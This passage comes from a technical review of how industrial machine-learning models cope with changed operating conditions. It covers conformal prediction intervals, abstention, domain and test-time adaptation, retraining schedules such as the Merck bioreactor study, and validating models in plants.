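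Lawal and colleagues found that reweighting often produces infinite intervals. Under mild shift, the finite intervals covered 95% of their cases, but on the three datasets with effective sample sizes of 38, 12 and 7, the intervals were infinite for 26%, 54% and 76% of cases. Using the exact ratios instead of estimates did not reduce the share. Under severe shift, an average of 85% of intervals were infinite, which is sensible when the old data contain no information about the new conditions. For the concrete samples, the few intervals that were finite had only 67% coverage.

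Reweighting can't correct concept drift, because it assumes that p(y given x) has not changed. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) instead assumes that a sensor's response to a given concentration and weather stays the same, while the concentrations themselves may change. Its method improved coverage in controlled shifts of air-quality data, but coverage remained well below target when the method was calibrated on spring data and used in autumn, or carried over from one year to the next.

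### Adaptive conformal inference

When true values keep arriving, a plant can adjust the intervals without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miss rate used to construct the next interval after each result:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α(t) by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

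In the example of a sudden bias of one standard deviation, α(t) has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.02 to restore 90% coverage. At this step size, coverage takes roughly 120 measured batches to return to 85%, or 40 days at three measurements a day. A step size ten times as large would shorten this to about four days, but three misses in a row would then push α(t) from 0.1 to below zero, making the interval infinitely wide. After the method adapts, the interval is 39% wider than before. This restores coverage but leaves the estimates biased, so a plant that can find and remove the bias should do that instead.

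Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of misses approaches the target however the data change. After T results, the difference is at most (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT), which is 181/T with the settings above. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than one percentage point takes 18,100 results, or more than 16 years at three a day. Real performance is usually much better than this worst case, but the guarantee does not apply to any particular week, and coverage could average 90% over a year by being 80% in one half and 100% in the other. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a successor that adjusts to the size of the shift and has bounds for shorter periods.

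Late measurements slow the adjustment. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which, with a delay of five batches, the result for batch 1 sets the interval for batch 6, the result for batch 2 sets that for batch 7, and so on. This creates five sequences, each updated with a fifth of the results, so the 120 batches become about 600. A plant could instead apply every late result to one shared α(t), but *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delayed updates can overshoot, because the plant issues several more intervals before it sees the effect of a change.

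The plant also has to measure a representative sample of batches. If staff measure only those whose intervals cross a control limit, the method estimates the miss rate from them alone and applies it to every batch.

### Leaving decisions to people

Abstention means that a model leaves some cases undecided and refers them to a person or a measuring instrument. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the classic approach, Chow's rule, under which a classifier decides only when it is confident enough given the costs involved. Suppose passing a defective part costs €200, scrapping a good one €10 and a manual check €2. If p is the probability of a defect, passing the part costs an average of €200p and scrapping it €10(1 − p). The cheapest policy is to pass parts with p below 1%, scrap those with p above 80% and check the rest.

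A stricter confidence threshold usually means fewer errors but more manual work. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) illustrates how poorly calibrated confidence scores can add work without preventing errors. Its surface-defect classifier sent every image with a confidence below 90% to a person, which was 237 of 270 test images (88%). It got the other 33 right, but it was also right on all 223 images with a confidence between 60% and 90%. Both of its errors were below 60%. Most of the manual checks were therefore unnecessary in this test, which used images from the same source as the training data.

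Changed conditions are more dangerous because the model may be confident when it is wrong. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that research on abstention usually assumes that new data resemble the training data. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when they don't by training three models on bearing vibration at 600 and 800 rpm and testing them at 1,000 rpm, on healthy bearings and three types of fault.

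| Model | Accuracy on all recordings | Accuracy on the most certain half |
|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | 40.6% | 55.8% |
| Logistic regression alone | 57.9% | 57.5% |

Calling every bearing healthy would have been right 50.0% of the time. With the combined model, a plant could send the less certain half of the recordings to an analyst and still get 44% of the rest wrong. Even among the most certain tenth of predictions, 15.5% were wrong. For logistic regression, leaving out the less certain half did not help. The test was hard because each example covered only about a third of a shaft revolution and the researchers did not correct the signals for speed. Better features might improve accuracy, but a confidence threshold chosen at the old speeds would still need testing at the new one.

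A plant can also use rules that refer cases regardless of the model's confidence, such as when the speed is outside the operating range or the material is missing from the training data. Like other input checks, these rules can miss concept drift.

Whichever rule it uses, the plant needs enough people to review the cases it refers. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, reviewing 5% of them at 20 seconds each takes just under three hours. If new lighting raises the share to 30%, the review takes almost 17 hours. Lawal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to handle such cases, with options such as a conservative default, an extra safety margin or a new measurement.

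## Adapting and retraining models after conditions change

When operating conditions change, engineers can adapt a model using unlabelled data from the new conditions, or collect labels (correct answers) and retrain it. The choice usually depends on how quickly labels arrive. A machine running at a new speed produces thousands of healthy recordings a day but may not develop a fault for years, so a diagnostic model has to adapt without examples of faults at that speed. A soft sensor gets a new label with every laboratory result, so engineers can retrain it regularly.

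### Giving the model the operating conditions

A vibration of 2 g may be normal at 3,000 rpm and alarming at 900 rpm. A model that receives both speed and vibration can learn the difference if its training data include both speeds. Engineers can also subtract the vibration expected from a healthy machine at the current speed and load, as Wheat and colleagues did for electric motors, and give the model only the remainder.

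Physics-informed models add known laws to the training. The algorithm then minimises

prediction error + λ × violation of the physical law

where λ is the weight of the penalty. For example, a heat pump that draws 6 kW from the outside air and uses 2 kW of electricity can deliver at most 8 kW of heat. If the model predicts 9 kW, the violation is 1 kW, and engineers can calculate it even for weather in which nobody has measured the output. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Robust Industrial Diagnostics*, a thesis on heat pumps, argues that such constraints make models easier to transfer to new conditions and other units. But conservation of energy doesn't determine how much heat a pump with a dirty heat exchanger will draw from the air, so the model still has to learn that from data.

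### Aligning source and target features

Much of the research on domain adaptation assumes labelled data from the source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain. A common approach is to train a network so that its features, the numbers it calculates from each recording, have similar distributions in both domains. The boundary the network learned between healthy and faulty recordings in the source domain should then also work in the target domain.

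One measure of the difference between the distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function such as k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. If s and s′ are source recordings and t and t′ target recordings, then

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

If a feature is 0 in every source recording and 2 in every target recording, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. MMD² is zero when the source and target distributions match. Training minimises the classification error on the source data plus λ × MMD².

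Alignment can cause large errors when faults are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half of the source recordings are faulty and the classifier flags exactly those. If the feature distributions match perfectly, it will also flag half of the target recordings. If only 5% of the target recordings are faulty, at least 45% will be falsely flagged. If all are healthy, as they often are after an overhaul, half will be falsely flagged. Alignment is imperfect in practice, which limits these errors, but a stronger alignment penalty makes them more likely.

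Engineers can avoid this problem by aligning healthy data only with healthy data, but they must then assume that faults shift in the same way. Suppose a lower speed reduces all vibration to 40%. A healthy bearing falls from 1 g to 0.4 g and a damaged one from 3 g to 1.2 g. Adding 0.6 g brings the healthy bearing back to its old level but leaves the damaged one at 1.8 g, below an alarm threshold of 2 g. Multiplying by 2.5 would restore both levels, but engineers can't tell from the healthy average alone which correction is right.

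### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, based on the unlabelled data it is processing. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. One test-time method, AdaBN, replaces the means and standard deviations from training with those of recent data. This can remove the effect of a new load, but it can also remove the effect of a fault. If a feature averages 1.0 in healthy bearings, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a damaged bearing at 1.8 is four standard deviations above the mean. Once the recent data come only from the damaged bearing, AdaBN sets the mean to 1.8, and the bearing's normalised value drops from 4 to 0, the same as an average healthy bearing's before adaptation.

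Another method, Tent, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy, which is −1 times the sum of p × ln p over the classes, where p is the predicted probability of each class. A prediction of 60% healthy and 40% faulty has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy doesn't depend on whether "healthy" is correct, so Tent can also make wrong predictions more confident.

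These adaptation methods come from image recognition, where recent data usually contain a mixture of classes. A machine typically runs healthy for months and then stays faulty until someone repairs it, so its recent data usually contain only one class. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, tested adaptation on such sequences from a gearbox and a motor. Each sequence went through three torque levels, with a fault starting halfway. Without adaptation, average accuracy was 81.5% on the gearbox and 81.0% on the motor. Six existing methods raised it by at most about two percentage points.

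For one motor fault, damaged bearing balls, four of the six methods lowered average accuracy from 85% to about 79%. At the highest torque level, these four scored between 53% and 58%. Half the recordings at that level were healthy and half faulty, so labeling every recording healthy would have scored 50%.

Liu and colleagues propose a more selective method. It keeps the original model unchanged and updates a copy, using the original model's predictions as labels. The copy learns only from recordings on which the original is more than 90% confident and whose torque-related features resemble those of the previous 50. This raised average accuracy to 91.8% on the gearbox and 90.7% on the motor. Some of the gain may come from better initial training, since only this method used torque measurements at that stage. All the data came from the same two test rigs, so the results don't show how well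 the method would work on another machine.

### Keeping faults out of the adaptation

An anomaly detector that adapts to every new reading can learn a fault as normal. To prevent this, *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) separates control settings, such as the flow of air and water into a system, from the resulting sensor readings. An autoencoder, trained on healthy data and then kept fixed, predicts what the readings should be. A small second network calculates a correction from the control settings alone. The correction changes when an operator raises the flow, but it does not hide a drop in pressure caused by a leak while the settings stay the same.

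In a test facility for mixed flows of air and water, AdaBN lowered the F1 score for detecting an air leak from 0.62 to 0.36, and alignment by MMD lowered it to 0.51. Sun and Fink's method raised it to 0.76. For a diverted flow, both standard methods raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.51, and Sun and Fink's method raised it to 0.69. Their method can still fail if a controller reacts to a fault. For example, if the controller speeds up a pump to compensate for a leak, the method's second network may treat the higher speed as an ordinary change of conditions.

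Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper with the same title, tested this approach on industrial pumps at two sites. They trained a model on one pump and adapted it to four others with about four months of healthy data from each. Operators later reported seven seal faults on these four pumps. The table shows how many of these faults each method flagged in the 14 days before operators reported them.

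| Method | Faults flagged in advance |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3 of 7 |
| AdaBN | 1 of 7 |
| MMD | 3 of 7 |
| Correction from control settings | 7 of 7 |

One of these leaks happened 19 months after the adaptation, and the method flagged it nine days in advance. However, two of the seven warnings came only one day ahead. The method also raised false alarms on 7% of healthy samples from one pump and none from the others, so its two successes on that pump may be partly due to chance.

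### Adapting with healthy data alone

Goodarzi and Schütze (2025), in *Practical Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Industrial Condition Monitoring by Leveraging Normal-Class Data*, stop trying to identify the type of fault after a shift and only test whether the machine is healthy. Their method has four steps:

1. Train several models on labelled data from the source domain.
2. After a change of conditions, collect healthy recordings and calculate the models' features for them.
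3. Scale the features and reduce those of each model to two principal components.
4. Score each new recording by its distance from the five most similar healthy ones.

The researchers tested the method on seven tasks from six datasets, with one source domain and two target domains per task. The shifts included new loads, bearings, sensor pairs and devices. One version used neural networks, and the other used classical models with engineered features.

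| Average result | Neural networks | Classical models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the source domain, no adaptation | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy in the target domains, no adaptation | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| AUROC in the target domains, adapted | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| False alarm rate when catching 95% of faults, adapted | 3.2% | 15.4% |

The apparent jump from 54% to 99% compares different tasks. Accuracy before adaptation often measured whether the model could name the fault or its severity, while AUROC afterwards measures only how well the model's scores separate healthy recordings from faulty ones. Doing this easier task well can still be enough for a useful alarm. On the electromechanical axis, earlier models identified wear stages on a new device little better than by guessing, while the neural-network version had an AUROC above 98% on both new devices.

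Even a false alarm rate of 3.2% is high when faults are rare. If one recording in 100 is faulty, about 23% of the neural networks' alarms and about 6% of the classical models' alarms would be correct. In the worst case, on bearings in a new position, the classical models flagged 52% of healthy recordings. A plant with only healthy data can choose a false alarm rate, but it can't set the threshold that catches 95% of faults.

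The test conditions also favored the method. Goodarzi and Schütze used 70% of the target data for adaptation, and a plant would have to wait to collect that much. The Case Western data include only one healthy configuration, so the healthy recordings for adaptation and testing came from the same bearings. A detector that flags any unfamiliar bearing, including a healthy replacement, could therefore score well. Goodarzi and Schütze did not compare their method with Tent or AdaBN, which they consider unsuitable when only healthy target data are available.

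### Retraining at Merck

When new labeled data are available, engineers can retrain a model on all data or only on recent data, or update it after every measurement. In just-in-time learning, they build a temporary model for each prediction from the most similar past cases. *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025) compares several of these approaches for bioreactors. In *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025), researchers retrained such models on 34 earlier runs plus new measurements from the current run.

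Gao and colleagues studied how often to retrain by replaying about 1,200 batches from five years of production at Merck, during which the raw-material vendor changed sites. They used a random forest to predict one quality value of one product. At three or four batches a week, retraining every five batches meant an update about every ten days, and retraining every 100 meant an update about every seven months.

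As before, errors above half the range between the control limits count as poor, and those between a quarter and half of it count as mediocre. Without retraining, many errors exceeded this range, and some were more than twice as large as the range. Retraining every 100 batches helped only a little. The table shows the approximate effect of retraining every five batches, compared with no retraining.

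| Errors | Sudden change | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 50% fewer | 5% to 20% fewer |
| Poor | 25% to 30% fewer | 10% to 15% fewer |

Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues report about 80% fewer "out-of-range" predictions for both kinds of drift. They do not explain how this fits with the much smaller reductions in the table. A plant planning a similar system should probably expect the smaller reductions.

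The team also compared a fixed window, containing only the latest 100 batches, with a growing one that kept all earlier data. After the sudden change, both worked about equally well when the model was up to date. The materials from the two sites hardly overlapped, so the decision trees could separate them and base predictions for new material mostly on new batches. They could do this even though 100 batches from the new site would make up only about 11% of a growing window that already held 840 old ones.

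Under gradual drift, the growing window gave steadier results. With a fixed window and retraining every 100 batches, some kinds of error became up to 40% more frequent than with no retraining. The seasons may partly explain this, because a window of 100 batches covers about seven months and the model then stays in use for another seven. A model trained mostly on winter batches may therefore have to predict summer ones.

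### Retuning and the worst errors

Engineers choose a random forest's hyperparameters, such as the number and maximum depth of its trees, before training. Gao and colleagues tested whether to search again for the best values of these two settings at each retraining. Retuning changed the share of mediocre errors by only 5 to 10 percentage points but improved the result for poor errors by 10 to 20 points. It also made the results more variable and increased training time by 40% to 60%.

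The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends retraining every five batches without retuning and calls this superior under all drift conditions. The results for mediocre errors support that conclusion better than the results for poor errors do. If the table's reductions in poor errors include the effect of retuning, as the text suggests, retraining alone would remove only about 5% to 20% of poor errors after a sudden change.

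Gao and colleagues argue against retuning because large errors are rare in a well-maintained system and don't justify the extra computation. But large errors are the most likely to lead staff to choose a bad combination of materials, and a random forest trained on 100 batches needs little computing time. A stronger argument against retuning is that comparing settings requires setting aside part of an already small dataset. A plant could retune less often than it retrains, or only when large errors persist, which the researchers also suggest.

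### Warnings from prediction intervals

Gao and colleagues also calculated 90% conformal prediction intervals around the forest's predictions. They counted a batch as a predicted failure if its interval crossed a control limit. This raised the share of out-of-control batches identified in advance from 1.9% to over 80%.

The practical value of this result is unclear because the researchers do not report how many good batches the intervals also flagged. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the control range. For viscosity limits of 48.5 and 51.5, each interval would span the estimate plus or minus about 0.75 units. The plant would then flag every batch with an estimate below 49.25 or above 50.75, including many that would turn out fine. If 5 of every 100 batches were out of control, and the intervals flagged 4 of them along with 19 of the 95 good ones, only 4 of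 the 23 warnings would be correct.

If all intervals are equally wide, this rule is the same as moving the alarm limits for the point prediction inwards. The rule does not make the forest better at predicting bad batches. The intervals give a plant a systematic way to choose how far to move the limits, and the plant should judge that choice by both the number of false alarms and the number of failures caught.

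Retraining improved coverage, which approached the 90% target when the researchers updated the model every five batches. But coverage was below the target for batches whose actual quality value was near the upper control limit, and the forest's errors were also larger there. Gao and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that something the plant does not measure affects the extreme batches.

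The researchers argue that this matters less in practice because staff choose material combinations with predictions near the centre of the range. However, they measured coverage by the actual value, and a batch predicted at the centre can still end up near the limit. Choosing the combination with the best prediction from many simulated ones also favours those for which the model is too optimistic.

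All the authors worked for Merck or its subsidiaries, the data are not public, and the test covered one quality value of one product. The test also replayed old records, whereas in live use the predictions would influence which batches the plant makes and therefore what data are available for the next retraining.

### Retraining on a schedule or after a trigger

Gao and colleagues did not test triggered retraining. They argue that it can only begin after predictions have got worse, and that the benefit of very frequent updates leaves little room for improvement. The first argument holds for triggers based on errors, but a plant can also react to a delivery from a new supplier before using the material. Updating every five batches means about 36 updates a year for each quality value. This takes little work if the checks are automatic, but if an engineer needs half a day to approve each update,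 approvals take 18 working days a year per model.

A trigger can also start retraining before the process leaves its limits. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello et al., 2026) describes a method for a gas separation process that starts retraining when a monitored index reaches an early-warning threshold. If the plant waited for a violation, it would operate outside its specification while engineers collected the data for retraining.

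Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model*, tested an error-based trigger for retraining. Their data come from an air preheater in a 660-megawatt coal-fired power plant, whose load rises and falls in cycles, though they present the work as a study of batch processes. A neural network predicted the drop in flue-gas pressure across the preheater, and the researchers retrained it when its average daily error was more than twice the original test error three times in a row.

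Models trained on January data reached this limit between 7 and 10 April. The researchers then updated the last layer of the network, updated all layers, or combined several updated networks. The table gives the typical error on the remaining April data after updates based on two periods of five or eight days each. The error in the original tests was about 0.038.

| Update | Five-day periods | Eight-day periods |
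|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| All layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Several networks combined | 0.056 | 0.065 |

The best update brought the error back to about its original level, but which update was best depended on the amount of data. The paper's text favours the combined networks for five-day periods, although the last-layer update had a clearly lower error. The test included only one period of failure, had no data from February or March, and did not compare triggered updates with scheduled ones.

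Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, do make that comparison, but with data on 1.35 million loans, not factory data. Their method, Drift-Triggered Reliability Control, does nothing when the inputs have changed little. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the predicted probabilities if they no longer match the observed defaults. After a severe change, it retrains the model. The researchers tested it on nine years of loans.

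| Policy | Average AUROC | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered updates | 0.641 | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. The researchers set the cost at 5 per retraining and 1 per recalibration. The policy's one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7, so the reported total cost of 12 probably includes the initial training. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested the policy, which a plant could not do in advance.

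Two other studies support drift-triggered retraining. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts the capacity needs of computer systems, it took less time than periodic retraining and had little effect on accuracy. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned policy did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even when labels arrived late. Neither result establishes that triggers are better in a factory, where they may have to rely on a few laboratory results a week.

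*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these approaches and is in use at several car-parts plants. Gu, Cook and colleagues work for Liveline Technologies, the company that developed it. The system manages more than 200 pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicts how a process will respond and the other chooses its settings. Every week, software checks whether performance has fallen, equipment has changed or enough new data have arrived. Each product has about one retraining a month. Equipment or process changes triggered 68% of these, and poor performance triggered the rest. The figures come from the company's own records, but they suggest that maintenance and production logs can be at least as useful as statistical alarms for deciding when to retrain.

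For a soft sensor with regular laboratory results and automatic checks, frequent scheduled retraining is a sensible default, with extra updates after known changes. Triggered retraining makes more sense when labels or approvals are expensive.

### What an update can break

Retraining can hide a fault that develops slowly. Suppose a bearing's vibration rises by 0.02 g a day, and a detector raises an alarm when a reading is 0.5 g above the average of the previous 30 days. That average lags about 15 days behind, so the difference stays at about 0.3 g. After 100 days, the vibration has risen by 2 g without an alarm. With a fixed reference from the last inspection, the detector would have raised an alarm after 25 days. Plants should therefore keep a reference from a confirmed healthy state and exclude doubtful data from retraining. In the pump study, Sun and colleagues excluded data from two months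 either side of every reported fault.

An update can also make a model forget conditions that will return. In *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) updated a motor-fault model while the load changed. When they used only recent recordings that the model had labelled itself, accuracy for an off-centre rotor fell to between 43% and 53%. Mixing in stored, correctly labelled examples from the original training data prevented this drop. They kept 100 examples per fault type and load, which takes little storage.

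Choosing a training window carries the same risk. At Merck, a 100-batch window in July would no longer include the previous summer. Gao and colleagues expect a growing window to work better when patterns return, and a fixed-length one to work better after permanent changes such as a new supplier. Engineers can also add a small set of saved examples from every season, product and known fault to the recent data. They should remove examples whose correct answer has changed, such as photographs labelled under an old standard for scratches.

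An update that improves a validated model's average performance can still make it worse in important cases. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 4% to 3% on a standard product that makes up 95% of production, but rises from 4% to 15% on a special product that makes up the rest. The overall error rate still falls, from 4% to 3.6%. An update may also change the scale of the model's scores, so that the old alarm threshold and prediction intervals no longer fit. For some systems, the law also limits which changes are allowed without a new assessment.

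### Testing and reversing updates

A fixed reference test set can reveal such losses before an update goes into use. It should contain examples of every important product, condition and known fault, and engineers should never train on these examples. They can then compare the old and new versions separately for each group. Rare faults need enough examples, because with only 20, a fall in recall from 95% to 85% means just two more misses on average. Using the same set to choose between dozens of updates gradually makes its scores too optimistic, so a second set for occasional checks is useful.

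A fixed test set cannot represent a supplier or product that did not exist when engineers assembled it, so they also need recent data that the retrained model was not trained on. In Gu and colleagues' system, a retrained model must meet minimum requirements and outperform the current one on held-out production runs. About 78% of retrained models pass these tests, so automatically installing every new model would be risky.

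The next step is a trial run, in which both versions receive live data but only the old one controls the outcome. Staff can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree, because the rest do not affect which is more accurate. On a line that inspects 10,000 parts a day, a disagreement rate of 0.5% means checking 50 parts. They should still check a random sample of the remaining parts, since both versions may make the same mistake.

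Trial runs are less conclusive when a model chooses process settings or raw materials. If the new version recommends a different combination of materials, nobody learns how that batch would have turned out. Engineers can test such a model first in simulation and then on a few batches with extra measurements. They also need to consider whether operators will accept it. Gu and colleagues report that when they removed a penalty for departing from usual practice, operators overrode 23% of the new control models, although these had met all technical requirements. The test covered only 15 models.

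If a new version of a model fails, the plant needs to be able to return to the old one quickly. Engineers should store each version with its data processing, thresholds and prediction intervals, because an old model may not work properly with new settings. They should also decide in advance what will trigger the return, such as a certain number of missed defects or an unusual rise in rejects.

The old version is not always a safe choice, since it may be the one that failed when conditions changed. Gu and colleagues therefore keep a conventional controller running in parallel, which takes over if the learned one is unavailable or recommends settings outside the permitted range. Similarly, people can check the parts in place of an inspection model, or the laboratory can measure every batch in place of a quality-prediction model, until engineers have a model that works under the new conditions.

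## From laboratory scores to performance in the plant

Measuring how much performance a model loses in the plant requires results for the same version of the model, calculated in the same way, before and during use. Such paired results are scarce. Many papers report accuracy from one setting and a benefit, such as time saved, from the other. A buyer would also want to know how long the plant trial lasted, how many parts the model judged, how many defects it missed, how many false alarms it raised and how often staff overruled it.

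### The few comparisons that exist

In a feasibility study, *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start*, Madavath, Aubeeluck and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise rotary milling tools by head shape and tooth pattern, so that a camera could check whether a pallet holds the tools on the order sheet. They trained on the manufacturer's catalogue pictures because no photographs from the packing line exist before the system is in place. Their best model scored 91.6% on catalogue pictures left out of training and 55.6% on 97 real photographs. With so few photographs, the second figure could be off by about ten points either way. The photographs did not come from a packing line, so the researchers call the gap between the two scores a lower bound.

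Data leakage caused part of the original gap between the catalogue score, about 97%, and accuracy on real photographs, about 51%. The catalogue shows the same tool with several coatings, so a random split put near-duplicates into both training and test data and raised the catalogue score. Colour mattered more than leakage. Converting all pictures to greyscale raised accuracy on the real photographs by 22 points, probably because the model had relied on the catalogue's colour grading. The team kept this change because it helped on those same photographs, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new ones.

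A small gap is not by itself a good sign. A network with no training on milling tools lost only seven points, but it fell from an already low 37% to 30%.

The best comparison for missed defects is the circuit-board study described earlier, although even this study ran the models on old records rather than in live production. The share of defects that its two models missed rose from at most 1% in testing to between 5% and 15% on later data.

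Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, describe an inspection system on a working kitchen-hood line in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood, and a model flags possible defects in the glass and metal. Glare from the overhead lamps made the model perform worse, so the team rearranged the lighting, fitted a polarising filter and added training images taken in the new light. The defect model then agreed with reference inspections about 85% of the time. A second model, which only tracks hoods along the conveyor, scored close to 100% on its validation data. Because the models do different tasks, the gap between their scores does not show a loss of performance from laboratory to plant.

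Most of the defect model's errors were false alarms on white hoods, where backlit button icons resembled defects. But the 85% accuracy does not measure how many defects the model missed. If 5 hoods in 100 are defective, the 15 errors could all be false alarms, or they could be ten false alarms and five missed defects. An operator checks every flagged area, which catches false alarms but not missed defects. Checking a hood now takes 61 seconds instead of 82, and operators look at the product 82% less often, as intended. This also gives them fewer chances to notice a defect that the model missed.

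For other reports, recall and the false-alarm rate have to be calculated from the published figures. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) tested a prototype for a cheese factory on 50 production runs. When the prototype raised an alarm, the product was defective 81% of the time, and when it did not, the product was satisfactory 76% of the time. These shares correspond to 17 of 21 runs with an alarm and 22 of 29 without. The prototype therefore caught 17 of 24 defective runs, a recall of 71%, and flagged 4 of 26 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 15%. Nearly half of the runs in this test were defective. If only one in ten were defective and both rates stayed the same, about a third of the alarms would be correct.

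*Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (2025) describes a camera system that monitors for signs of a cobble, a jam in which hot steel leaves its path. In cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, the models detected 92.5% of vibration anomalies. In use, the system helped to prevent nearly ten cobbles in a month. Because a prevented jam leaves no record, that count depends on someone's judgment of what would have happened without the alarm. Comparing jams per 1,000 tonnes in the months before and after installation would be stronger evidence. The paper also gives a false alarm rate of 2.8%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. The system processes 42 frames a second, so false alarms on 2.8% of frames would mean more than one a second, while 2.8% of all alarms might be one a month.

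Some plant results are partly simulated. Gu and colleagues measure control by process capability, the distance from the process mean to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations. They report 2.63 without control and 3.37 to 3.81 with learned control, an improvement of 28% to 45%, but the 2.63 comes from a simulation with their own process model. A conventional controller reached 3.05, so the gain over what a plant would otherwise use is 10% to 25%. Even at 2.63, the nearer limit is almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so higher capability doesn't show that the new controller prevented any bad parts.

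### Running alongside the existing inspection

A plant can produce the missing comparison by running the model on every part while still using the existing inspection to accept or reject parts. The trial should last long enough to include every regular product, every shift and at least one maintenance stop. Inspectors should not see the model's results, because people who see them tend to agree with them.

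Existing inspectors also make mistakes. Madavath and colleagues cite a survey that puts error rates in complex inspection tasks at 20% to 30%. If an inspector overlooks a scratch that the model finds, a simple comparison with the inspector's results will count the model's correct alarm as false. A third, more careful check can settle such disagreements.

Comparing the inspectors' results with the model's also gives an estimate of how many defective parts both missed. Suppose the inspectors find 40 defective parts in a week and the model finds 45, and both found 36 of these. The model found 36 of the inspectors' 40, or 90%. If it finds 90% of all defective parts, there are 45/0.9 = 50 in total. Together, the inspectors and the model found 40 + 45 − 36 = 49, so both missed about one.

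This calculation assumes that the two methods miss defects independently. If both tend to miss faint scratches, the true number of escapes is higher than the estimate.

### Seeded defects and repeated tests

Natural defects may be too rare to test a system quickly, so engineers can put known defective parts into the normal flow. In *Trust, but verify*, Muriki, a food safety manager, argues that an AI system doing the job of a critical control point needs the same validation as any other. A critical control point is a step at which a food plant has to stop a hazard, such as a piece of metal. Plants commonly test metal detectors at these points by sending test pieces through at regular intervals. If a test piece passes undetected, everything made since the last successful check is suspect. On a line that makes 600 packs an hour and is checked every two hours, up to 1,200 packs would be suspect.

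The choice of defects strongly affects the result. Suppose a model catches 99% of deep scratches and 60% of faint ones. A test kit with equal numbers of each gives a recall of about 80%. If nine in ten scratches on the line are faint, recall there is about 64%. Engineers should therefore report results for each type of defect and weight them by how often the type occurs. They should also include borderline parts, which are easy to leave out because people disagree about them.

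In *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) describe a formal acceptance test for a machine that inspects strips of five plastic vials. The customer supplied 141 defective strips and 120 good ones. The machine inspects each strip ten times and must classify it correctly at least seven times. To be accepted, it must do at least as well as human inspectors on the same strips. It classified 96.4% of the strips correctly, with similar results for good and defective ones. The paper does not give the inspectors' score, so readers can't tell whether the machine passed.

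Repeated runs show whether a decision is stable, but the seven-in-ten rule can hide unstable ones. If the machine catches a defect 80% of the time, it has an 88% chance of catching it in at least seven of ten runs, which counts as a correct classification. On the line, each strip goes through only once, so a fifth of the strips with that defect would pass. The rule made little difference in this test, where accuracy without it was 95.9% at slightly different thresholds. A plant should still ask for the results of single runs.

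The acceptance test should also run on the installed machine. Ferrari and colleagues took their training images on a laboratory copy of the camera station. On the real machine, the liquid moves more before the vials reach the camera. Based on experience with earlier machines, they expect this to have no effect, and a test on the line would check that.

### Audits of accepted parts

Seeded defects cover only faults that someone thought of, so plants also need to audit parts that passed. Chip making shows how wrong an assumed escape rate can be, although it relies on conventional tests. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), which draws on a large fleet of computers in use, puts the number of defective chips that passed factory tests at about 5,000 per million, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. The figure includes early-life failures,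 so the factory could not have caught all the defective chips. Proving that a single chip was defective could take experts several months, which helps to explain why the gap can persist.

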